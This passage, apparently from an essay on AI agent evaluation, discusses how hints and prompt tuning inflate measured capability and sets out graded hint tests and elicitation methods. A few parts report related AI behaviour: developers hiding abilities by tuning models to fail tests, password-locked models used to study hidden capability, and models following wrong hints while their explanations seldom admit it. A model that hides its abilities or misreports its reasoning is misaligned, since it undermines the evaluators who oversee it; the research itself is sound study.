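More recently, an agent in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) depended on a single complete worked problem. The agent uses Llama 3.3 70B to calculate the forces on a loaded beam by writing a program for a specialised engineering library. Its prompt includes the worked problem, several shorter examples of how to use the library's functions, a list of reasoning steps and some rules about the code. With the full prompt, the agent solved each of three new problems in 99.6% to 100% of 500 runs. Without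 the worked problem, it failed every run because it left out parts of the program or put them in the wrong order.

The model did have some knowledge of beams. When it answered directly, without writing a program, it averaged between 73% and 94% on four sets of simpler problems. The example supplied the workflow for this library, which the agent could then apply to new cases. For example, one of the three test problems had a beam fixed at only one end, an arrangement that did not appear in the prompt.

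### Prompts that improve after each failure

Liu, Geng and colleagues added the shorter examples to the beam prompt to address common errors in the programs the model wrote. Three of these examples show a concentrated load inside a stretch of beam that also carries a spread-out load, an arrangement found in two of the three test problems. Without the shorter examples, the agent solved those two problems in 2.6% and 29.6% of runs, and the third, in which the loads are apart, in 62.3%.

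This is good engineering if the aim is a dependable tool. In a test of what the model can do alone, the same process lets the tester's knowledge into the prompt, and it can do so without anyone intending to give a hint. Suppose, to continue the invented backup case, that the tester starts with a goal-only instruction and reads the failed runs. In some, the agent trusted a status message that was out of date. In others, it used an old copy script although dbkeep was on the server. The tester adds two sentences:

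- "Check the state of the system yourself before you rely on a status message."
- "Where a server has several tools for a job, use the one with the most recent configuration."

The tester wrote both to correct mistakes that this agent made on this server, although they look like general good practice and neither mentions backups or dbkeep. After a dozen such revisions, the prompt may contain most of a plan, with each part phrased as ordinary advice. A reader who sees only the final version can't tell which sentences came from failed runs, so evaluators need to keep the earlier drafts.

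Software can now revise prompts. *GEPA* (2025) describes an optimizer that runs an AI system on some tasks and collects its reasoning, tool calls and results. A language model then explains what went wrong and proposes changes to the prompt. The optimizer tests the new versions, keeps several that have different strengths, and combines what worked in each. The optimizer beat MIPROv2, an earlier leading optimizer, by more than 10%, and often made large improvements after only a few runs.

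That efficiency helps developers but creates a risk for evaluators. If developers can find rules that raise a score in a few runs, they can also put knowledge of the test tasks into the prompt by revising it after only a few runs on those tasks.

### Choosing among prompts

An evaluator can introduce the same problem by trying several existing prompts and reporting the best result. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) showed how much this had contributed to earlier results. Researchers had credited language models with learning tasks from a handful of examples, but had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. The paper calls this *tuned* few-shot learning. In *true* few-shot learning, researchers may use only the handful of examples, even to choose the prompt.

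They compared the two on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. For each kind they had about 12 differently worded prompts and five examples, and they tested nine models. One way of choosing a prompt was *cross-validation*, which hid each of the five examples in turn and checked how well the model predicted it using each prompt and the other four examples. Another way checked how well the model predicted each example using the prompt and only the examples before it.

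Both methods picked prompts that scored 5 to 7 points below the best one on average. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For the largest version of GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. In about 27% of cases, the prompt it chose was around 13% less accurate than an average one.

A score from the best prompt therefore depends on all the labelled examples used to find that prompt. Someone with only the five examples cannot reliably find the prompt that produced the published score. The models are old, but this reasoning doesn't depend on which models were tested.

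Some of the advantage of a chosen prompt may be luck. Suppose the backup agent has a true success rate of 20% with each of ten goal-only wordings, and the tester runs each wording 100 times. The highest of the ten scores will be about 26% on average. If the tester then runs that wording another 100 times, the expected score on the new runs is 20%.

Rerunning the same task doesn't correct for knowledge that has entered the prompt. If the tester's new sentence steers the agent to dbkeep, it will do so in every later run on that server. The tester has to try different tasks to find out whether the prompt contains good general instructions or a description of one test.

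### Tasks that nobody has tuned on

The usual safeguard is to divide the tasks before working on the prompt. The evaluator revises the prompt on *development tasks*, then freezes its wording and runs it on *held-out tasks*, which played no part in the revisions. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, did this when they used an optimizer to choose demonstrations for a question-answering agent. The optimizer worked with 100 questions, and they scored the agent on 200 others. In one version, the optimizer used 50 of the 100 to collect candidate demonstrations and the other 50 to compare them.

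Kapoor and colleagues found that many agent benchmarks had inadequate held-out sets or none at all, which let developers take shortcuts, even unintentionally. They argue that the right kind of held-out set depends on how general the agent is supposed to be. To measure how well an agent repairs backups on one company's servers, an evaluator may only need new faults on those servers. To support a claim about server maintenance in general, the evaluator would need to test the agent on different kinds of maintenance job, preferably with software that the development tasks didn't include.

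The evaluator also has to keep the prompt unchanged after seeing the held-out results. If the agent does badly and the evaluator rewrites a sentence and runs the test again, the held-out tasks have become development tasks, and the next score has to come from a new set of held-out tasks.

Held-out tasks can show whether a prompt is fitted too closely to the tasks used to write it, but they do not remove hints that help on new tasks too. If every server in a held-out set also runs dbkeep, a prompt that names the program will work just as well there, even though the agent did not find the program by itself. Similarly, the documents in SkillsBench give expertise for whole classes of problem, so they should also help on new ones. To measure that kind of help, evaluators need other comparisons, such as replacing a demonstration with an unrelated one or with one that shows only the format.

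## Removing the hints while keeping the task specified

To find out how much the hints in a prompt contributed to a success, an evaluator can run the test again without them. The risk is cutting part of the goal as well, and then blaming the missing hints for failures that the incomplete goal caused. The following procedure guards against that mistake:

1. Write down exactly how the test decides whether a run has succeeded.
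2. Mark every phrase in the prompt as goal specification or hint.
3. Check that the agent understands the goal from the specification alone.
4. Write versions of the prompt that delete or replace one kind of hint at a time.
5. Run every version on the same tasks, with the same tools and limits.

A test that keeps the goal specification fixed and varies only the amount of hinting is a *graded hint test*.

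### Sorting the phrases

The evaluator uses the written success check to classify each phrase, by imagining a run that ignores the phrase but otherwise reaches the required result. The phrase is part of the goal specification if that run would fail the check, and a hint if it would pass.

This test gives the backup prompts the same labels as before, unless the checking script can open only files made by dbkeep. In that case, the name dbkeep would be more than a hint, and the evaluator should either state the file format in every version of the prompt or write a script that accepts other formats.

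A loose check makes the later steps unreliable. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair 500 real software faults from the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, and 85.0% of its repairs passed the benchmark's hidden tests. An AI auditor then looked for inputs on which a passing repair behaved differently from the official one, and the score fell to 58.2%. The measured benefit of help also depended on the check. A structured description of the required behaviour raised the model's score by 12.8 points on the hidden tests, but by 21.8 points under the stricter audit.

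The evaluator has to check everything the model reads for hints, including the text that the scaffold adds to the user's request. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two scaffolds for testing how well models use tools. One adds about 200 words, which only specify the output format. The other adds about 2,000 words, including worked examples, a procedure for listing known facts and making a plan, and a step for revising the plan.

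### Checking that the agent understands the goal

The evaluator can test understanding in a fresh session with the goal-only prompt. The agent restates the goal and constraints in its own words and then judges some finished outcomes. For the backup task, these could be:

- a complete backup from tonight, made with the old copy script (success)
- a backup from tonight with one table missing (failure)
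- a complete backup from last night (failure)
- a complete backup from tonight, made after stopping the database (failure)

An agent that rejects the copy-script backup has read the goal too narrowly, and one that accepts last night's backup has missed part of it. The sessions in which the agent restates the goal and judges sample outcomes should be separate from the test runs, because the samples may give away a method and restating the goal may prompt the agent to plan.

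An agent can miss part of its task even when the specification is complete. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that spent about two weeks reducing the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Their instructions from the start were to keep improving on each new record, but the agents missed this, and the company's staff had to explain that beating 3,500 steps was not enough. Prime Intellect found that this clarification mattered a lot, although it added no information about how to train the model.

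In one condition of Ma and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a formal specification of each repair before making it, and AI auditors checked the specification without seeing the repair. The auditors rejected 92% of the specifications from tasks the model failed and 51% of those from tasks it solved, usually because the specifications covered only part of the required behaviour. A poor restatement of the task is therefore a warning sign of failure, but many agents that write one still succeed, perhaps because writing a formal specification is harder than understanding the request.

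Reading the failed runs can also show whether the prompt left out a requirement. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of coding sessions with a simulated user, has separate labels for requirements the agent never received, misunderstood, or understood but implemented badly. A requirement that never reached the agent is a fault in the test. An evaluator who fixes this fault has to add the new wording to every version of the prompt.

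### Removing one kind of hint at a time

Suppose the company in the backup example tests its two hints separately and together, again with 100 runs per version. The figures are invented.

| Added to the goal-only prompt | Runs in which the agent repaired the backup |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Neutral text as long as both hints | 19 |
| List of steps | 31 |
| Name of the program | 52 |
| List of steps and name of the program | 90 |

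The value of the list of steps depends on where the evaluator starts. Adding it to the goal-only prompt gains 11 repairs, while deleting it from the full prompt loses 38. Both figures are correct, because the steps are much more useful to an agent that knows which program to use. Statisticians call this an *interaction* and measure it by comparing all four combinations:

interaction = both − steps only − name only + neither = 90 − 31 − 52 + 20 = 27

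If each hint added the same amount with or without the other, the result would be zero.

Testing every combination of *k* hints takes 2^*k* versions, which is manageable for three hints (8 versions) but laborious for six (64). A smaller design tests the task with no hints, with each hint alone, with all the hints, and with each hint left out in turn. For six hints, this takes 14 versions and shows whether a hint's value depends on the others, though not always which ones.

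Deleting a hint also shortens the prompt, and length alone may affect how well a model does. The evaluator therefore replaces the hint with neutral text of similar length that is unrelated to the task, such as a description of the company's offices, much as Sha and colleagues used irrelevant documents in SkillCenter. Here the neutral text made almost no difference, so the extra words can't explain the gain from the hints. Replacement is also safer than deletion when other sentences refer back to the hint, because an instruction to "run it again" makes no sense once the sentence before it is gone.

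Demonstrations need two further controls because they convey several things at once. A *format-only example* uses a dummy tool unrelated to the task to show how to issue a command and what a reply looks like. An *unrelated example* is a complete solved task of similar length in the same format, such as resizing a folder of photographs. If the format-only example works as well as the original demonstration, the agent only needed to learn how to enter commands. If only the unrelated example works as well, it may have taught a general habit, such as checking the result before finishing. If the original demonstration works better than both, the extra gain probably comes from the plan or facts it contains.

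Unrelated examples can also harm performance, as they did for Verma and colleagues' household agents, so the evaluator should include a version with no examples. Otherwise, the harm from an unrelated example may be mistaken for a benefit from a relevant one.

### When a phrase is both specification and hint

Some phrases are hard to remove because they both hint at the solution and specify the task. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *SWE-Bench Pro*, which has 1,865 programming tasks from real projects. Solutions are graded by hidden tests that often require a particular function name or error message, so a good solution that uses another name would fail. Deng and colleagues therefore add a list of requirements to each problem description and, where necessary, an interface that gives the required names.

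In one task, the agent has to make the online library catalogue Open Library fetch missing book details from Google Books. One requirement is that `affiliate_server.py` contain a function named `stage_from_google_books`. If a hidden test calls that function, the name is part of the goal specification. But the requirement also reveals which file to edit and suggests how to divide up the work. Another requirement names a list in a different file that must include Google Books, and an unaided agent might have overlooked that list. Deng and colleagues write that the requirements never leak solutions, but these two reveal where some of the solution's code goes, even if they contain none of it.

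Deng and colleagues then removed the requirements and interfaces, leaving only the problem descriptions. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to hidden tests that reject valid solutions. Those tests probably explain a large part of it, but the deleted text also contained locations and details of the expected behaviour that may have helped the agents find a solution. The experiment removed all of this at once, so we can't tell how much each part contributed.

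An evaluator could separate the hints from the task specification by restoring only the names, with a sentence such as "the tests will call a function named `stage_from_google_books`". The difference in results between that version and the full prompt would show how much the other details helped. Programmers could also review the rejected solutions, or rewrite the tests to accept any program that behaves correctly, but this would take more work.

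Ma and colleagues came closer to separating the parts by running Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 500 tasks with different kinds of help. They repeated some conditions with three systems for checking formal proofs.

| What the agent received besides the original report of the fault | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A proof checker, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
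| The files and functions to change | 88.2% |
| A proof checker and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The proof checker made little difference by itself, so it can't explain the result in the last row. Knowing where to make the change added 3.2 points. The correct specification added another 6.9 on average, although it also revealed which functions were involved. So even this strong model sometimes failed because it had not worked out everything the repair had to do.

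To keep these specifications from giving away the repair, Ma and colleagues had an AI auditor try to reconstruct the official repair from the specification alone. They rejected a specification if the auditor succeeded or if the text mentioned changed names or file paths, with a few exceptions. Other evaluators can use the same check. If a second model can describe the method after reading only the goal specification, the specification probably contains a hint.

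A list of permitted answers creates the same difficulty as a required function name. In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked eight models to diagnose what, if anything, had gone wrong in 400 short synthetic records of agents' work. One version of the prompt listed nine possible labels, including choosing the wrong tool and continuing for too long. The other asked for a diagnosis in the model's own words. The models' agreement with the official answers fell from 69–95% with the list to 54–62% without it, a drop of about 15 to 40 points for each model.

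The list specifies which answers the grader accepts, but it also gives the model hints about what to look for. A model that would never have proposed outdated memory as an explanation may recognise it on a list. The grading also differed between the two versions, because a program had to convert each free answer into one of the nine labels. It did this by matching words, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 when no words matched. Mazaheri and Mazaheri estimate that this put 3% to 5% of the free answers under the wrong label, which would explain only a small part of the drop. But nobody checked the conversion independently, and a correct diagnosis may not fit any of the nine categories well. Running the program on the short justifications that models wrote when they had the list would be one way to check it, since the intended label is known in those cases.

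Sometimes evaluators want the agent to work out unstated requirements, as programmers often have to. They can then score this separately from the rest of the task. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) keeps the user's original request and uses evidence from the project's development to compile a reference list of important details that the request leaves out.

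### The speedrunning benchmark

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) reports a large graded hint test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on a fixed set of eight processors. Over 21 successive records, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three.

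Each of the benchmark's 19 tasks gives an agent the training program behind one record and asks for a faster one. The agent may also receive a hint describing how the next record-holder improved the program, in one of three formats: pseudocode (an outline of the code change), a description in ordinary language, or a miniature research paper. Zhao and colleagues also tested the pseudocode with the description, and all three formats together. The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers:

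share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

If the old record is 10 minutes, the next record is 8 and the agent's program takes 9.5, the agent has recovered 25% of the improvement. This measure is the same at every level of hinting, so the agent always has the same definition of success.

Zhao and colleagues ran four models in five scaffolds that search for solutions in different ways. They did three runs for each combination of task, scaffold and hints. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human improvement on average. The table shows how two of the models did with each kind of hint. Each range covers the averages for the five scaffolds.

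| Hints | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% |
| Description | 16–26% | 6–10% |
| Miniature paper | 12–25% | 9–20% |
| Pseudocode and description | 27–38% | 20–28% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% |

Pseudocode helped o3-mini most, and adding the description to the pseudocode lowered the model's score in every scaffold. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, but much better with all three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 often left the program almost unchanged when it had no hint, and introduced errors when it tried to implement a complicated hint. An evaluator who tried only one hint format would have reached the wrong conclusion about at least one of these models.

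Even with the best hints, the agents recovered less than half of the improvement, so finding the idea was only part of the difficulty. Supplying missing information did not always help. One record depended on FlexAttention, a software module that may have been released after the models' training data ended. When Zhao and colleagues added text from a blog post explaining the module, o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10% to 6% and DeepSeek-R1's from 9% to 7%.

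A model keeps what it learned in training even when the hints are removed from its prompt. The records are public, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that the ideas behind them may be in the training data. Starting an agent from the latest record keeps it from copying a later program that it has already seen, but it may still know relevant ideas from published research. This knowledge is part of the agent, so a result that relies on it still counts as evidence of what the agent could have done in this environment. Such a result is much weaker evidence that the agent would find comparable improvements to an unfamiliar program.

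Without hints, newer models do far better than earlier ones. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models worked without internet access on another version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of minutes. Their instructions included the rules, the goal and the fact that a better method existed, but no description of that method. The starting program took 3,290 steps and the best human one took 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap, and Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%. None of the models found a fundamentally new method, and all the techniques that worked resembled published ones.

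These percentages aren't directly comparable with Zhao and colleagues' scores. The newer agents had one large gap to close instead of 19 small ones, and much more time. Fable 5 had closed only about 41% of the gap after a day and needed almost nine days to reach its final result. Prime Intellect also started several runs for most models and continued the best one, so the figures may be well above a model's average.

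One of the rules files accidentally overstated how much the results vary by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and these runs were concentrated among the best results. In 42, it also discovered a smaller source of variation that Prime Intellect had deliberately left out. If the instructions had explained both, nobody would have learned which agents could find this out unaided.

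Access to other people's solutions can matter as much as hints in the prompt. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiment, GPT-5.5 could read competitors' public records and got down to 2,950 steps. In the later one, it had no internet access and got down only to 3,234. It also had less time and a different starting point, so we can't be sure that losing the records explains the whole difference. But Prime Intellect had already noticed that its agents needed new human records to keep improving. When it required them to use original ideas, they failed to beat the starting program.

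### How many runs are enough

Tasks vary widely in difficulty, so an evaluator should compare the versions of a prompt task by task, as the paired design of SkillsBench allows. Suppose an agent attempts 40 tasks once with hints and once without. It solves 14 tasks both times, fails 15 both times, solves 10 only with hints, and solves one only without them. It scores 60% with hints and 37.5% without, a difference of 22.5 points.

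The 29 tasks with the same result both times provide no evidence about which version is better. Of the other 11, ten had better results with the hints. If hints made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.2% of the time. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 to 37 points. Treating the two sets of results as if they came from unrelated tasks would give a wider interval, from 1 to 44 points, because it ignores that some tasks are harder than others.

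The same agent can also get different results on the same task. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how much coding agents can speed up programs, ran two agents repeatedly on its 32 tasks, and their overall scores varied between runs with standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. A three-point gap between two prompts could easily be chance if each had only one run. Repeating every task several times in each version reduces this noise but doesn't increase the number of tasks, so the evaluator should average the runs for each task before comparing versions.

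A score of zero is easy to overinterpret. If an agent's true success rate is *p* and its runs are independent, it will fail 30 times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^30. That probability is still 5% when the success rate is 9.5%, so 30 straight failures rule out only success rates above about 9.5%, with 95% confidence.

As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the success rate after *n* failures and no successes is about 3/*n*, so 60 failures bring the limit down to roughly 5% and 300 bring it down to 1%. This matters when an agent produces an outcome occasionally without being asked but never in a short goal-only test. If its true rate is 5% in both situations, it has a 21% chance of failing all 30 instructed runs, so the two results do not contradict each other.

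These limits apply only to the tasks the evaluator has sampled. An agent that fails thirty times on one server might do much better on another. A confidence interval that includes zero doesn't show that a hint was useless, since the interval may also include a large benefit. Evaluators should decide before the test which comparison matters most and how small an effect they need to detect. If they don't choose a comparison in advance, six versions of a prompt give them 15 pairs to compare, and one of those may well look impressive by chance.

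### What to publish

Readers can judge an instructed test only if they can see what the agent was told. An evaluation should publish:

- the success check, as a working script where possible, and the results of the test of understanding
- the full text of every prompt version, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and anything the scaffold adds, with each phrase marked as specification or hint
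- the reasons for classifying any phrase that does both jobs
- the model version, tools, time limits and budgets, and any differences in these between the versions
- earlier drafts of the prompt, and which tasks were held out while the evaluator revised it
- the result of every run on every task, with confidence intervals for the main comparisons

Zhu and colleagues give a good reason to include the scaffold's text. If two evaluators each report a "tool-use score" but only one scaffold contains a planning procedure, readers will credit the model for what the scaffold contributed.

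Publishing a test in full can spoil it, because later models may train on the tasks. Deng and colleagues keep 858 of their 1,865 problems private so they can check later whether models have overfitted to the public ones. An evaluator who keeps tasks private can still publish the prompt template and some sample tasks, and let an outside reviewer inspect the rest.

The main result should state what help the agent had. For the invented backup agent, it could read: "The agent repaired the backup in 20 of 100 runs (95% interval 13% to 29%) when we told it only the goal, the constraints and how we would check the result. It repaired the backup in 90 of 100 runs (83% to 94%) when we also gave it a list of steps and the name of the program."

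## Whether a hint supplied the knowledge or brought it out

Telling the invented backup agent the name of the program, dbkeep, raised its successes from 20 to 52 in 100 runs. The agent may never have heard of dbkeep, or it may have read the manual during training and not thought of the program until the prompt mentioned it. In the second case it had a *latent ability*, one that an agent has but does not show in ordinary runs, and an evaluator who removes the hint will underestimate what the agent can do.

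Language models often fail to use what they know. In the web-search tests described earlier, models could supply facts one at a time but failed to combine them when answering a question. *From Storage to Access* (2026) cites further evidence that asking a model directly underestimates what it can recall, that rewording a question can change the answer, and that a model's internal states can contain signs of the truth missing from its answer.

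A hint that only reminds an agent of something it already knows is still help. Someone who has forgotten the combination to a safe can't open it, even if they would recognise the number at once. To predict what an agent would do without instructions, evaluators need to know whether the goal alone would prompt it to recall the knowledge, and they can test this directly by giving it only the goal. Whether the agent already had the knowledge matters more when evaluators want to know what it could do for someone who writes the prompt carefully.

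### METR's case for generous help

*Elicitation* is prompting or training meant to bring out abilities that a model already has. METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines aim for a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement. Such improvement is plausible because people who steal or download a model can retrain it, and the users of a popular model will try many prompts. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to conceal a model's abilities by adjusting it to fail the particular tasks in a test.

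Under the guidelines, the tester improves the agent on development tasks, runs it on the test tasks and then sorts the remaining failures. A *spurious* failure is weak evidence about the agent's ability and has an easy fix that would work for almost any task. The agent's code may have cut off the instructions, or the agent may have submitted an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left. The tester can fix the fault and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. A *real* failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, and it counts as a failure on a test task. METR also describes *tradeoffs*, where a fix that helps on one task may do harm on another. Testers can patch these during the test, or work on them beforehand and count any that remain as failures.

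A failure caused by missing knowledge can count as spurious or real, depending on how widely the missing information would help. If the model lacks something useful on every task, such as the current date or how its tools work, the failure is spurious, and the tester may add the information to every prompt. If it lacks a fact or advice specific to one task, the failure is real. This rule might allow "find out which programs are installed before choosing one". It would exclude both hints in the backup prompt, the name dbkeep and the list of steps, even though the procedure is designed to be generous.

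The rule doesn't separate reminding from teaching, though. METR allows a prompt to give today's date, which tells the agent something new, but would count a failure as real if the agent had forgotten dbkeep and only needed a reminder. METR calls its recommendations reasoned guesses and had not tested whether its categories behave as described. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* warns that the method overestimates ability if testers wrongly treat failures as spurious, and may underestimate it if an easily fixed limitation never shows up as a specific failure.

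### Tests that separate a reminder from a lesson

*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) distinguishes between a prompt that triggers knowledge already in the model and one that injects knowledge from outside. A single success could have come about either way, so the evaluator needs further runs in which the two explanations predict different results.

The evaluator can also have the agent write the plan. In a separate session, the agent reads the goal-only prompt, inspects the server in its starting state and writes a plan without carrying it out. The evaluator then substitutes this plan for the human one. If the agent succeeds about as often as it did with the human plan, it already had the knowledge or could work it out. If it still succeeds in only 20 of 100 runs, the result is harder to interpret, because writing a useful plan is a separate skill, and agents in SkillsBench did worse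 with documents they had written themselves. The evaluator should therefore read the plans too. A plan that names dbkeep shows that the agent knew of the program or found it on the server, even if the other steps are poor.

A good plan doesn't prove that the agent remembered the method. *From Storage to Access* points out that when a model writes intermediate text, researchers can't cleanly separate recall from reasoning or retrieval. The distinction hardly matters for an uninstructed run, since an agent that can work out a plan by reasoning doesn't need to be given one. But asking the agent to stop and plan may matter.

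The evaluator can also ask the agent to pick the true plan from among decoys of similar length and detail. With four plans to choose from, an agent that guesses will be right 25% of the time. If we assume the agent either knows the plan or guesses, the share of trials in which it knows is (share correct − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4), so 85% correct answers would mean it knew the plan in 80% of trials. But recognising a plan is easier than producing one, just as the models that diagnosed faulty agent records did better with a list of possible faults. Failure is therefore more informative than success, because an agent that can't beat chance probably learned the plan from the hint.

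Testers can put a misleading hint in the task itself, such as the name of the wrong program. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026) gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini medical questions with a hint pointing to one answer. The models scored 99% or 100% when the hint was right, but they also gave the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time when it was wrong, so their scores with correct hints are poor evidence of medical knowledge.

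Following a wrong hint is also poor evidence that a model doesn't know the answer. The wrong hints lowered accuracy by 65 to 74 percentage points, so the models must have answered at least that share of the questions correctly without hints. Their explanations did little to show whether they had relied on the hint. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned it, and Claude acknowledged it in about half of the cases where the hint was wrong.

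Another test replaces the hint with a cue that contains nothing specific to the task, such as "check your assumptions". If the cue raises the success rate as much as the real hint did, the hint taught the agent little. If the cue has no effect, the agent may lack the knowledge or may just need a more specific reminder, as people sometimes need the first letter of a name. *Base models*, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, can benefit greatly from cues without correct content. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between accuracy with no examples and accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. As in the earlier experiments with random labels, the examples still showed the format and the kind of question.

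Running many more attempts without hints can reveal knowledge that the agent seldom uses. If the agent thinks of dbkeep in one run out of 200, the chance of seeing this at least once is 39% in 100 runs and 99% in 1,000. Those few runs might be lucky guesses, since the name suggests a database tool. To check, the evaluator could install a dummy program with an equally suggestive name, say dbhold, and see whether the agent tries it as often.

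Finally, the evaluator can test whether the benefit carries over to related tasks that need different facts. Suppose the agent has read that it should use dbkeep for backups, and then has to repair a mail queue, which requires another specialised program that nobody has named. If it now looks for the right program, the hint probably prompted a general habit, but if it goes back to the old scripts, the hint supplied only a fact about that server.

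*JEF-Hinter* (Nekoei, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model reads records of earlier runs by web agents, including failed ones, and turns them into short hints. The system can draw hints from the same task with a different goal, or exclude that task and draw them only from others. The paper reports that hints work in both settings. However, the model that writes the hints may be stronger than the agent, and some of the records came from GPT-5, so the hints may contain knowledge the agent lacked. An evaluator could use the system to test whether hints only remind the agent of what it already knows, but would have to use the agent's own runs and have the agent write the hints.

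Evaluators need to check these tests on models whose abilities they already know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained such models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Without it, the ability is present but hidden. A useful test should give different results for a locked model and for one that never learned the skill.

*The Elicitation Game* compared ways of recovering abilities hidden behind a password. Further training worked best. Adding examples to the prompt or writing the start of the model's answer worked moderately well, and directly altering the model's internal activity did not work. A prompt-based test can therefore miss an ability the model is known to have. But a password is an artificial obstacle, and different prompts may work on a model that merely fails to think of something.

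### Telling agents that a task is learnable

Some of the best evidence on cues comes from experiments in June 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to learn a hidden judge's preferences. The agent wrote prompts for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which used them to write poems. The judge, also Opus 4.6, scored the poems, and each score used up part of a budget of 100, 1,000 or 10,000. The experimenters ran this several times for each of five judges with different preferences, and rated the agent's final prompt.

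They added two kinds of text to the agent's instructions. The *learnability* message said that the agent could learn the judge's preferences from the scores, that some prompt would average about 9 on the judge's scale, and that a prompt scoring about 4 was far from the best. The *strategy* message advised the agent to keep looking for different hypotheses, inspect good and bad examples, and run controlled comparisons. Neither message contained anything about what the judge liked.

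With GPT-5.5 as the agent and a budget of 1,000, the learnability message alone raised the final score from 0.133 to 0.412 on the experimenters' normalised scale. Opus 4.6, given both messages, did better without using more of the budget. With a budget of 10,000, it used fewer scores than it did without the messages and wrote about 1.3 times as much text, so it was thinking more about each result.

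Encouragement alone was less effective. A long instruction to try hard that didn't mention the task did not help, although the experimenters acknowledge that a better version might. They also told the agent to work harder each time it submitted an answer. In 13 of 15 such runs with a budget of 10,000, the agent said it had run out of useful ideas or already had the best prompt, with more than half its budget left on average.

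The agents evidently already had the ability to find better prompts, because nobody told them what the judge preferred. But they also learned from the learnability message how high a score was possible, which they could not have known otherwise. An agent that has reached 4 cannot tell whether it is near the limit. Once it knows that 9 is possible, it has a reason to doubt its current ideas and look for different ones.

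### Statements that a solution exists

Telling an agent that a problem has a solution can change how long it should keep searching. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a problem is solvable, and that each attempt at a solvable problem has a 2% chance of success. After 100 failures, it should put the chance that the problem is solvable at only about 12%, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds at about 0.2%. An agent that knows a solution exists should still give the next attempt a 2% chance, so it has good reason to continue even though it knows no more about the method.

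Such information was harmless for Dotty, who had only one door, but it can determine whether an agent gives up when there are thousands of things to try. It affects people too. After an OpenAI model solved a famous geometry problem in May 2026, the mathematician Thomas Bloom and colleagues used similar techniques on another open problem. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* quotes Bloom's explanation that people try harder "once you know that something might be possible". Bloom and his colleagues also had a new technique to try, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of encouragement.

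In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. The conjecture applies to any network of points joined by edges in which no single edge is the only link between two parts. It states that some collection of loops in the network covers every edge exactly twice. The model's prompt included an explicit instruction to assume that a proof existed.

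OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* tells the model to assume that "a complete affirmative proof exists", and not to answer that the problem is open. Much of the prompt specifies the goal, for example by giving exact definitions and listing partial results that would not count. It also gives weak hints about a plan, in which up to 64 agents should explore different approaches, such as flows and embeddings, and check candidate proofs for particular mistakes. It doesn't reveal how the proof works.

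In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that most of the prompt is there to make the model put in enough effort. Models often try to avoid unsolved problems by pointing out that people have failed to solve them. The prompt also told the model to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up, but the model needed just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

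OpenAI's assumption that a proof existed encouraged the model and also steered it towards looking for a proof rather than a counterexample. If the two had seemed equally likely, that would have given the model one bit of information. OpenAI could not have known that a proof existed, because nobody had one, but its assumption turned out to be right. By contrast, a tester who already has the solution gives the agent knowledge by assuring it that one exists.

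The same assumption would have misled the model in the geometry problem. Paul Erdős had conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and OpenAI (2026) reports that its model disproved the conjecture while working through a collection of Erdős problems. Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* reports that the accompanying paper includes the successful prompt. EPRINC (2026), a research foundation, describes the prompt as a precise statement of the problem and a demand for a complete solution, with no research directions. Such a demand may suggest that the problem is solvable, but it provides much less information than an instruction to assume that the conjecture is true.

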